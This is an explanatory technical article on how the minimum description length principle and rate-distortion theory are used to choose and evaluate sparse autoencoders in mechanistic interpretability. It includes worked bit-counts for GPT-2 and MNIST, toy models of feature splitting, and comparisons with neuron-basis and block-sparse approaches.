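# Minimum description length and sparse autoencoders in mechanistic interpretability

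## Description length and sparse autoencoders: the ideas needed

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which comes from statistics and information theory, is a rule for choosing the statistical model that lets a sender state both the model and the data in the fewest bits. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to use the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what the network computes. Since 2024, interpretability researchers have borrowed the MDL principle, most visibly to choose between sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that rewrite a large network's internal states as sums of a few readable parts. Some have also connected it to rate-distortion theory, the study of how few bits a signal needs at a given accuracy, and to parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms.

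A description length depends on choices about what the message describes, how exact it must be, and what counts toward the total. A different choice can reverse a ranking based on description length.

### Codes, probabilities and the two-part message

The number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model assumed to have produced them. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description, which determines both the number of parameters and their values. Maximum likelihood alone, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, cannot determine the number of parameters, because a model with extra parameters always fits at least as well.

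To count digits, we need a link between probability and length. For example, three symbols a, b and c that occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 can be given the codewords 0, 10 and 11. No codeword begins another, so a receiver can split a run of digits into symbols without separators. The codewords are 1, 2 and 2 digits long, and each length equals −log₂ of the symbol's probability. The average length is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits per symbol, and this average of −log₂ p is the entropy of the source.

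This match between codeword lengths and probabilities holds in general. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains that short codewords are scarce, just as large probabilities are scarce because probabilities must sum to one. A binary code has room for at most two codewords of length one and four of length two. For any distribution p, there is a code of this comma-free kind with lengths −log₂ p, rounded up. Rounding aside, no other code is shorter on average if the data follow p. Rounding adds at most one bit to a whole message, so MDL work ignores it. MDL work also never builds the codes, because it needs only their lengths.

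Rissanen's original scheme is the two-part code. The sender first encodes a hypothesis H, then encodes the data D using H, so the total description length is L(H) + L(D|H). The second term is −log₂ of the probability of D under H.

Suppose a coin lands heads in a fifth of n tosses. A fair-coin model has no parameters to send and takes 1 bit per toss. A biased-coin model takes only 0.722 bits per toss, the entropy of a one-in-five event, but the sender must first state the number of heads. That number has n + 1 possible values, so sending it takes log₂(n + 1) bits.

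| Tosses | Heads | Fair coin, bits | Biased coin, data part | Biased coin, model part | Biased coin, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 14.4 | 4.4 | 18.8 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 7,219.3 | 13.3 | 7,232.6 |

After ten tosses the bias is not worth mentioning. After twenty it just about is, and after ten thousand a parameter costing 13 bits saves nearly 2,800. One could go on adding parameters. A first-order Markov chain lets the chance of heads depend on the previous toss; it has two parameters, so at ten thousand tosses it costs another 13 bits, and if the tosses are in fact independent it wins back less than one bit on average. At the absurd end, a ninth-order chain can give the ten tosses of the first row probability one. The data part drops to zero, while the model has 2⁹ = 512 parameters and costs about 1,770 bits, all to avoid sending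 ten. (Its starting state alone already contains nine of the tosses.)

The weak point of this method is L(H). Once H is a probability distribution, it determines the code for the data, but nothing comparable determines the code for hypotheses. Grünwald stresses that the same hypothesis can have a short description under one code and a long one under another. Even the coin code above uses more bits than it needs. Coins with very similar biases are practically the same, so the sender can round the bias to steps of about 1/√n, which shortens the parameter's description from log₂ n to roughly ½ log₂ n bits. The sender must also choose the code before seeing the data, since otherwise they could encode that data as the single digit 1.

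Later theorists tried to remove the arbitrariness. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) centres on the normalized maximum likelihood code, which adds a penalty based on how well the model could fit every possible data set. For discrete data, the penalty is the logarithm of the sum, over all possible data sets, of the highest probability the model can give each one. The penalty is zero for a model with a single distribution. For the biased coin it is ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant, as in the careful two-part code.

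### Activations and superposition

Interpretability researchers mostly want to describe activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 768 entries. Each layer also contains a larger set of individual units called neurons.

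Anthropic (2023) explained that its researchers had stopped interpreting networks neuron by neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A commonly cited example is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a plane has only two perpendicular directions, but a network could use three, each of length one and at 120 degrees to the others. When only the first feature is present, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and discarding the negative readings recovers the feature exactly. When the first two are present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which gives the right features at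 half strength. When all three are present, they cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works as long as features seldom occur together. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives limits on how many features can be stored this way.

If superposition is right, the neurons are the wrong units, and one needs a method for finding the hidden directions.

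### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The classic kind passes the input through a narrow middle layer. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in their primer in *Position* that an SAE's middle layer may instead be far wider than the input, but only a few of its entries may be nonzero at once. The reasoning is that a collection of texts touches on a vast number of concepts, but any single passage touches on very few.

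Write x for the activation. The encoder computes coefficients z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Each column with its coefficient is one feature, and the number of columns is the SAE's width. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

that is, the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' sizes. A larger λ pushes more of them to zero. What researchers would like to penalise is L0, the number of nonzero coefficients, but a count gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, so the sum stands in for it. The substitute has a side effect, since it also shrinks the coefficients that remain. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and use a TopK rule, which keeps the K largest coefficients and zeroes the rest.

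Early SAEs trained on a small one-layer language model produced features with clear labels such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". There are too many features to label by hand, so a second language model usually compares texts on which a feature is strong with texts on which it is weak, and proposes the concept that separates them. This description is scored by how well it predicts the feature's values on other texts.

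### Sparsity as a stand-in, and how it breaks

Those scores are slow to obtain and can't be differentiated during training. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) say in *Interpretability as Compression* that this is why researchers fell back on L0 as a proxy for interpretability. L0 is a reasonable proxy up to a point, because a person can read a list of twenty features that account for an activation but won't read a list of two thousand.

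But L0 counts only the features in use, not the bits needed to describe the dictionary. A million GPT-2 activations, each with 768 entries stored at 8 bits, take up about 6.1 billion bits. An SAE whose dictionary has one column for each of these activations would have an L0 of exactly 1 and zero reconstruction error. It would be perfect by the usual measures, but it would have learned nothing, because its dictionary is a copy of the data set. Its full description would be longer than the raw data, since the dictionary takes the same 6.1 billion bits and the index adds about 20 bits per activation. This is the same problem as with the ninth-order Markov chain. Real dictionaries do not go that far, but favoring low L0 pushes them in that direction. A milder result is feature splitting, where one feature breaks into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. To address this, Ayonrinde and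 colleagues selected SAEs by description length instead of L0.

An SAE can be treated as a two-part code. The sender transmits the decoder once, then a short list of coefficients for each activation. The encoder is not transmitted. If the dictionary has a fixed size, the decoder's share of the total description length shrinks as the data set grows. This need not happen if the dictionary grows with the data, as it does when it stores every activation as a separate entry.

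Signal processing faced this problem more than a decade earlier. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) complained that people chose the sparsity level and the dictionary size by cross-validation or ad hoc rules. A standard method for removing noise from images required its user to set a patch width, a dictionary size, an error constant and a number of iterations, among other settings, with no justification for any value except that it worked. Goodness of fit can't settle these choices, because larger models include the smaller ones and so fit at least as well. Ramírez and Sapiro instead counted the bits needed to describe the coefficients, the dictionary and the leftover error, and chose the combination with the lowest total. As a sanity check, they also required that total to be lower than the number of bits needed to send the raw data,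 which rules out the million-column dictionary.

SAE users tend to leave the reconstruction error out of the description length. Hinton and Zemel (1993), in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, had already derived a training objective for autoencoders that minimises the information needed to describe the code vector and the reconstruction error together. When both are counted, their relative weight is no longer a free choice. In the image-denoising work that Ramírez and Sapiro built on, the total is the squared error divided by twice the noise variance, plus the length of the coefficients. This has the same form as the SAE loss, but the noise variance sets the weighting that SAE users choose by hand through λ. Because an SAE's message omits the error, the receiver gets only an approximation, and the message's length means little unless the allowed distortion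 is also stated.

In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied description length to language models in a related way. They proposed judging a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, not by its accuracy alone. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as part of speech, from a network's activations.

### Where sparse autoencoders stand in late 2026

Studies of SAEs have produced mixed results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and argues that much of the apparent disagreement comes from conflating different claims. An SAE may recover the true underlying features, which researchers can check when they planted those features themselves. Its features may also have descriptions that predict when they fire, belong to the computation the network performs, or help with a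 task, but none of these properties guarantees another. Recovery can be sensitive to the SAE's settings. In one synthetic test with 128 planted features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 but 23.4% at K = 50. On a benchmark for steering a model's output language, a simple difference of average activations scored 84.5 and the SAE version scored 42.3, although the two used different layers, so the SAE's dictionary may not be the cause of the gap. The survey recommends starting with a supervised probe when the target is already known, trying directions taken directly from activations when the goal is control, and using an SAE when a reusable vocabulary of features would help with discovery.

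Peng and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. In the large negative evaluations, researchers named the concept in advance. These evaluations include 113 text-classification tasks where classifiers built on SAE features failed to beat classifiers built on the raw activations. In the successes the paper cites, such as finding which concepts predict engagement with news headlines, researchers had no particular concept in mind at the start. This is a fair reading of the evidence, and it considerably narrows what SAEs are useful for.

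A more radical objection is that the neurons never needed replacing. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had worked with Chris Olah on the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), because nothing later in the network uses the supposedly hidden combination. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job.

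Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" to the output in both cases. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they trace circuits directly on neurons.

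Neurons are attractive for description length because anyone who has the network already has them, so there is no learned dictionary to send. The sender must still list which neurons are active, however. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. That leaves 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. If every selection of 320 is equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 1,600 bits per token and layer, and the activation strengths take additional bits. A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that must be kept falls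 from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

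## Choosing a sparse autoencoder by the length of its explanations

"Features as The Simplest Factorization", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, was an early attempt in interpretability to choose a dictionary's size by counting bits. It proposed defining features as the dictionary and coefficients that together take the least information to write down.

They tried this on synthetic data, made by projecting sparse vectors with a known number of underlying factors into 32 dimensions. For each learned solution, they fitted a histogram to the dictionary and coefficient entries, summed −log₂ of each entry's probability, and plotted this total information against the reconstruction error. The curve "bounced" where the dictionary size matched the true number of factors, and solutions of that size gave the best trade-off between information and error. They wrote that similar bounces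 in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find.

### The protocol

In October 2024 Ayonrinde and colleagues turned the idea into an explicit communication protocol. A sender wants a receiver to rebuild a set of activations to within a tolerance ε. The tolerance can apply to the reconstruction error, or to the rise in the network's own prediction loss when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. The message is a two-part code made up of the coefficients z and the decoder, so DL(SAE) = |z| + |Dec|, both in bits. The minimal description length is then

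MDL_ε(x) = min DL(SAE), subject to Loss(x, x̂) < ε,

and an SAE that reaches this minimum is ε-MDL-optimal. In practice they assume a large data set and drop |Dec|.

A powerful nonlinear decoder could perhaps rebuild the activations from fewer bits, but the explanation would be harder to understand because the meaning of each coefficient would depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations, e(z) ≈ Σ e(zᵢ). Summing here means joining phrases or adding activation vectors. They argue that nobody can learn how every pair of features interacts, since a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs. Someone who strengthens one feature to steer the network also needs to predict the effect without checking all the others.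 An ordinary SAE meets the requirement because its decoder only adds vectors.

From this they conclude that the bits must add too, so that the description length is the sum of the entropies of the individual features' coefficients. That doesn't follow from the definition, because a decoder can add its vectors one by one while the sender uses a joint code that exploits which features tend to occur together.

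When the distributions are unknown, there is a rougher upper bound,

DL ≲ L0(B + log₂ D),

where B is the number of bits for each nonzero coefficient and log₂ D is the number needed to say which of the D features it belongs to. At a fixed error, a lower L0 usually requires a larger D, so the shortest description should lie somewhere between the extremes. The selection procedure has five steps:

1. Set the tolerance ε, using held-out data if the data set is small.
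2. Train a range of SAEs that stay within it.
3. Round the coefficients more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance. This gives the precision they need.
4. Compute the entropy of each feature's rounded coefficients and add up the results.
5. Keep the SAE with the lowest total.

Which SAE gives the shortest explanations may depend on ε. A commenter on the forum version of Ayonrinde and colleagues' paper asked whether one SAE might be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. The reply was that this probably happens when all coefficients have the same precision, but that nobody had tested it rigorously.

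### The GPT-2 arithmetic

The main worked example is an open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000. Coefficients can't be negative, so an 8-bit number without its sign takes B = 7 bits. The bound is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw entries at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. (Raw entries can be negative, so they should have the eighth bit, which makes 6,144.) Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance and the raw entries lose nothing. But 1,405 is an overestimate. If each feature is coded separately and all fire equally often, the support takes about 652 bits instead of 950, and the total is about 1,107.

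They also consider a sparse extreme, a dictionary with one vector for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257, so picking out a sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The paper gives the total as 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but its formula adds the two numbers, which gives 2,006 bits when L0 = 1. When a reader asked about this on the forum, the reply confirmed the multiplication and pointed out that even 1,999 exceeds 1,405.

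But a dictionary that memorises its data, like the million-column one described earlier, only has to store vectors for sequences that occur. With a billion stored tokens, the index takes only 30 bits. The table, which extends the paper's figures, spreads the dictionary's description length over those billion tokens.

| Description | Coefficients, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total |
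|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 features | 1,405 | 0.13 | 1,405 |
| One vector per stored activation | 30 | 5,376 | 5,406 |

If only the coefficients are counted, the memorising dictionary's description is 47 times shorter than the SAE's, and it reconstructs the activations without error. Its total description length is greater only because storing each of its vectors takes 768 × 7 bits, a term that Ayonrinde and colleagues drop as negligible. Measuring the error on held-out data would also count against memorisation, since stored activations reconstruct new ones badly, but then the error tolerance would exclude it rather than the description length.

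### Handwritten digits

The paper's one experiment uses MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest coefficients across a batch so that some images can use more features than others. They compared settings that all reached a squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding the coefficients to about 5 bits changed the error by only 0.0001.

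Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and their description length rose in proportion to L0. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 learned features that resembled whole digits from the data set, but their descriptions were also long because it took many bits to specify which features were active. Description length was lowest between these extremes, where the features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share, a sensible way to break digits down. This fall and rise in description length is the sort of bounce that the Anthropic researchers had hoped to see outside synthetic data.

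This is weak evidence for a general method, though. The experiment used one set of simple images and no language model, and the claim that the features are readable rests on looking at a sample of pictures, since nobody scored their readability. The calculation also leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so storing a thousand features at 5 bits per pixel would add about 65 bits per image, as much as 13 coefficients. Counting those bits would move the minimum towards narrower SAEs.

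The procedure also requires training many SAEs in the ordinary way, because it only chooses among trained ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest including the entropy in the training loss instead. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) later applied the criterion to a vision model's activations, again to compare SAEs after training.

### Feature splitting and hierarchies

Some feature splitting is useful, as when a feature for mathematical terminology splits into separate features for quantifiers and category theory. But splitting can also be excessive, as in one SAE that learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

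Ayonrinde and colleagues' toy model of unwelcome feature splitting has two on/off features, A and B. An SAE can give each its own direction and add the two directions when both are present, or it can learn three features that never fire together: A alone, B alone, and A with B. Both dictionaries reconstruct equally well. Splitting into three always lowers L0, from p_A + p_B to p_A + p_B − p_AB, where p_AB is the probability that both are present, so a criterion based on sparsity always favours it. The description length can rise or fall. It goes from H(p_A) + H(p_B) to H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB), where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p.

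The table applies these formulas to invented probabilities, in which A and B each occur on a tenth of tokens. The last column, which has no equivalent in the paper, gives the length of a single joint code for the four possible combinations of A and B.

| Case | Dictionary | L0 | Bits, features coded separately | Bits, joint code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (p_AB = 0.01) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
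| | Split in three | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| A and B nearly always together (p_AB = 0.09) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.595 |
| | Split in three | 0.11 | 0.598 | 0.595 |

Splitting increases the description length by 0.016 bits per token when the features are independent and reduces it by 0.34 when they nearly always occur together. The two options have equal description lengths at p_AB of about 0.025, when B accompanies A a quarter of the time.

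The joint code is the same length whether or not the features split, because both dictionaries encode whether A is present and whether B is. The preference therefore comes entirely from coding the features separately. Separate codes waste bits on the three split features because they don't account for only one firing at a time, but they waste many more on A and B when the presence of A nearly guarantees B. Minimising the sum of the separate code lengths amounts to looking for features that are as statistically independent as possible. That is a reasonable aim for someone who wants to understand features one at a time, but it comes from independent additivity rather than a preference for short messages.

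The toy model also leaves out strengths. If A and B always had the same strength when both were present, the split dictionary would need one number where the other needs two. Splitting would then give the shorter description at anything above about 1.6 bits per strength, even if A and B occurred independently. If the strengths vary separately, one fixed direction can't reproduce the pair, and the split dictionary may exceed the error tolerance.

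The other toy case is a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so a conventional SAE may learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which never fire together. A tree-shaped code would first encode whether an animal is present and, only if one is, encode whether it is a bird. This code has expected length H(p_A) + p_A H(p_B/p_A), which is always less than the conventional H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B). Its L0 is higher because a bird now activates two features. The paper gives the new L0 as p_A + p_{B|A}, but this is a slip. The bird feature fires with probability p_B, so the expected L0 is p_A + p_B.

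Suppose a fifth of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. The conventional pair has an L0 of 0.2 and needs 0.938 bits, while the tree has an L0 of 0.3 and needs 0.922. The difference in bits again comes from the code. Coding "animal" and "bird" separately would need 1.191 bits, and the conventional pair would also need only 0.922 if the code used the fact that its two features exclude each other. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that trees are compatible with independent additivity because people can understand each tree as a unit. That may well be true, but allowing trees and no other joint codes is a judgement about what people find easy to understand, and it affects which SAE has the shortest description.

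Newer experiments suggest that much splitting may come from setting L0 too low. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, so most features did not keep splitting. A feature for the prefix "a" got worse as the SAEs grew, then recovered at the largest widths. This decline disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones. They use "description length" to mean the maximum number of active features, not a number of bits. If this result holds for language-model activations too, the way to fix the letter-P features may be to allow more active features rather than use a narrower dictionary.

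### Two explanations for one activation

In a later paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) credit description length with solving three problems: undesired splitting, the choice of width, and the lack of a unique explanation.

The uniqueness problem can arise even with a fixed dictionary. Suppose it contains f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁. The activation f₁ + f₂ has the coefficients (1, 1, 0), but it also equals (1 + α)f₁ + f₃, which has the coefficients (1 + α, 0, 1). Both lists use two features and reconstruct the activation exactly, so they have the same L0 and reconstruction error. If the feature labels are even slightly inaccurate, the two lists may read quite differently. The encoder's output doesn't settle which list to use, because the encoder isn't part of the message and another encoder trained on the same dictionary might produce the other list.

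The proposed remedy is to choose the list that takes fewer bits. With α = 3, the alternative list needs f₁ at strength 4. If f₁ usually has a strength near 1, a strength of 4 is rarer and takes more bits to encode, so (1, 1, 0) is the shorter choice. Choosing the smallest sum of coefficients would give the same answer, but it would add a third criterion to accuracy and sparsity, and it is hard to justify the sum over, say, the sum of squares.

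Description length usually breaks the tie, but not always in the intended direction. Suppose strengths 1 and 4 have probabilities 1/4 and 1/16, and so take 2 and 4 bits to send, but f₂ fires on one token in 1,000 and f₃ on one in 100. Sending f₂ takes about 10 bits and sending f₃ about 6.6, so the list with f₃ is now shorter by 1.3 bits. The frequencies also depend on which lists some encoder chose in the past, so the result still depends partly on the encoder.

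Another answer is to restrict the dictionary. Peng and colleagues assume that small sets of dictionary vectors never come close to cancelling out. A dictionary B must satisfy ‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖, with γ above zero, for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. No activation can then have two different exact descriptions with k features each, because their difference would be a nonzero v with Bv = 0. The three-vector example violates the condition because f₃ − f₂ + αf₁ = 0. The condition gives uniqueness without counting bits, but ordinary SAE training does nothing to guarantee that it holds.

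Hierarchies leave a milder ambiguity in the choice of dictionary. If a child feature fires only when its parent does, one can subtract a multiple of the parent's direction from the child's and raise the parent's strength to compensate. Peng and colleagues point out that each feature still fires on the same inputs as before. A label based on when a feature fires would still apply.

### From short to understandable

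A short and accurate description can come from the wrong dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 mixed pieces of correlated features into every one of its own features. Its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE made from the true features and held to the same L0. They also proved that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

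With a tolerance of 3, selecting by description length would pick the wrong features here. The mixed SAE qualifies, and the rough bound with 7-bit coefficients gives it a description length of 63 bits. The true dictionary needs more active features to qualify, and at its natural L0 of 11 its description length is 139 bits. A much stricter tolerance would exclude the mixed SAE, and training at an L0 of 11 did recover the true features, but someone has to know to set the tolerance that low.

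Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which the dictionary's vectors are, on average, closest to perpendicular, a criterion that needs no tolerance. In their toy model, this is the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model, it is the L0 at which classifiers built from a few SAE features perform best. They think most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

A long description can still consist of readable features. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) pools the features of several SAEs, which makes the combined L0 large. The researchers scored the features with language models and concluded that the combined L0 was not a reliable proxy for interpretability. Description length would be no better, because the lengths of the pooled SAEs add up when each is coded separately. However, the researchers scored each feature by itself, so the scores don't measure the effort of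 reading a longer list.

That effort is hard to express in bits, because people don't use the code that the sender and receiver share. A receiver who has the decoder can identify a feature from 15 bits, but a person needs its label. For a single token, 65 ten-word labels add up to 650 words. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the companion to *Evaluating Explanations*, accepts that the best explanation depends on the recipient's concepts and prior beliefs, and on what they want to do with it.

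Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of entities (L0 for an SAE), the description length, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. They call the right measure for interpretability an open question, which seems to conflict with their statement that description length solved three problems. They also worry that some SAE features are effectively free parameters, because they improve the reconstruction but have little effect on what the network does. Setting the tolerance on the network's own loss would catch some of these features. The protocol allows this, but the MNIST experiment used reconstruction error.

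## How few bits can describe an activation, and when its features can be recovered

Rate-distortion theory goes back to Claude Shannon. For a source X, a reconstruction X̂ and an error measure d, its central quantity, the rate-distortion function, is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to average d(X, X̂) ≤ D.

The rate-distortion function R(D) is the minimum of the mutual information I(X; X̂) over all ways of producing a reconstruction X̂ from X with average error at most D. The mutual information is the number of bits the reconstruction carries about the original. No code that meets this error limit can use fewer than R(D) bits per signal on average, but codes that encode many signals together can get arbitrarily close. For a Gaussian variable with variance σ² and squared error, R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter.

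SAE papers usually plot L0, the number of active features, against reconstruction error. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats this plot as the SAE's rate-distortion frontier and assumes that the sender and receiver already share the dictionary. It uses L0 as the rate, although L0 counts features rather than bits.

The GPT-2 SAE from the last section has 65 of its 25,000 features active. Sending the 65 index numbers one after another takes 950 bits, but about 300 of those bits encode only the order of the indices, which the receiver doesn't need. Specifying which of the C(25,000, 65) possible sets is active takes log₂ C(25,000, 65), or about 647 bits. An SAE with a million features and the same L0 would need 994 bits to specify which features are active, but an L0 plot would show no difference between the two SAEs.

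L0 also leaves out the precision of the coefficients. At 7 bits each, the 65 coefficients take 455 bits, which brings the message to about 1,102 bits. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention SAEs with binary codes, which send no strengths, but point out that this changes the trade-off between rate and distortion. Finally, the plot shows how large the residual is but not how many bits it would take to send. Cutting the error from 7% of the variance to 1% could take up to 1,078 more bits (384 × log₂ 7), nearly as many as the whole SAE message.

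### A baseline without sparsity

Ayonrinde and colleagues set their 1,405 bits against 5,376 for the raw activations, which have no error beyond rounding. A fairer baseline would be allowed the same error as the SAE. The calculation below is not theirs, but it is short. Suppose the 768 entries are independent Gaussians with equal variance, and the receiver accepts an error of 7% of that variance. The rate is

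768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1,473 bits.

For a given total variance, this source is the hardest to compress under squared error, so real activations need at most this many bits. (Rounding each entry separately, as a practical code would, takes about a quarter of a bit more per entry, bringing the total to roughly 1,670 bits.) Accepting the error therefore saves 3,903 bits without using sparsity. That is 98% of the SAE's saving if its message takes 1,405 bits, and 91% if it takes 1,102.

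Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, and a Gaussian code can exploit this by reverse water-filling. The sender picks a level θ, sends nothing for directions whose variance λ is below θ, and uses ½ log₂(λ/θ) bits for each of the others. In a hypothetical spectrum where a tenth of the directions held 90% of the variance, the same 7% error would take about 500 bits, less than half the length of the SAE's message.

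The SAE's features may still be real and useful. The 1,102 bits are an overestimate, because some features fire far more often than others and a better code would use that. The Gaussian code also sends hundreds of numbers for every token, which nobody could read as an explanation. But the baseline shows that a saving over raw activations isn't evidence that the network's features are sparse. For that, the SAE would have to use fewer bits than a Gaussian code fitted to the real covariance, at the same error.

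### Blocks instead of single directions

*Structuring Sparsity*, which Thomas Fel and colleagues at Goodfire published in June 2026, counts more of the message's length than L0 does. It starts from the premise that some concepts need more than one direction. For example, the orientation of a curve in an image varies around a circle, and an ordinary SAE covers that circle with many features, each responding to a narrow range of angles.

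A block-sparse featurizer instead groups its dictionary into G blocks of b vectors and lets k blocks be active at once. An active block can use all b of its coordinates, which can be positive or negative. The overall size of the coordinates gives the strength of the concept, and their direction gives the variant, such as the angle of a curve. With b = 1, this is essentially an SAE with signed coefficients.

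Blocks make the support much cheaper. An SAE with the same number of active vectors has to pick out kb of Gb, while the block code only picks out k of G. With 8,192 blocks of three vectors and 32 blocks active, that is 298 bits instead of 902. The total length at distortion δ is

L_δ(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L_δ(z) + L_δ(r) + L(D)/N,

for the support, the coefficients z, the residual r and the dictionary D, whose cost the N tokens share.

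The researchers estimated the middle two terms by water-filling. They measured the variance of each block's coordinates when the block was active, and the variance of the residual in each direction. They then summed ½ log₂(variance/δ) over the variances above δ, weighting each block by how often it fires. A block is a b-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, so it has b(768 − b) free parameters. Each parameter takes ½ log₂ N bits to describe, where N is the number of tokens, like the coin's bias in the first section. For 8,192 blocks of three vectors, the dictionary takes 187 bits per token if a million tokens share it, and 2.5 if a hundred million do.

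To choose δ, they rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and fed them to linear probes trained on the unrounded activations. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until R², the share of variance explained, fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

They then trained three designs in 96 settings each, with block sizes from 1 to 32. In the Grassmannian design, which keeps the vectors within a block perpendicular, blocks gave shorter descriptions than the b = 1 SAE at every width and sparsity. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best size shrank as the dictionary widened. Blocks given 16 dimensions used only about three on average, measured by stable rank. With an unconstrained dictionary, the best block size was one, two or three dimensions,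 so in some settings the ordinary SAE did as well as any block. The third design, which shrinks weak blocks to zero, tolerated the largest blocks but left more residual to encode. The minima were shallow, and the researchers trust only the direction of the effect, not any particular block size.

To avoid jumps in the estimate, the researchers replaced the clipped formula with ½ log₂(1 + variance/δ). The two formulas agree when the variance is far above δ, but a good featurizer leaves a residual with less variance than that. If the residual variance were exactly δ in all 768 directions, the clipped formula would give 0 bits and the smooth one 384. The smooth formula therefore penalises error within the accepted tolerance, and larger blocks leave less of this error. This may well not change the ranking, but the minima are so shallow that it could move them.

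A test with planted features avoids these coding choices. The researchers hid 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space, half of them single directions and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres. The block designs recovered individual factors with an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. But the data followed the block model's assumptions, so the result shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold.

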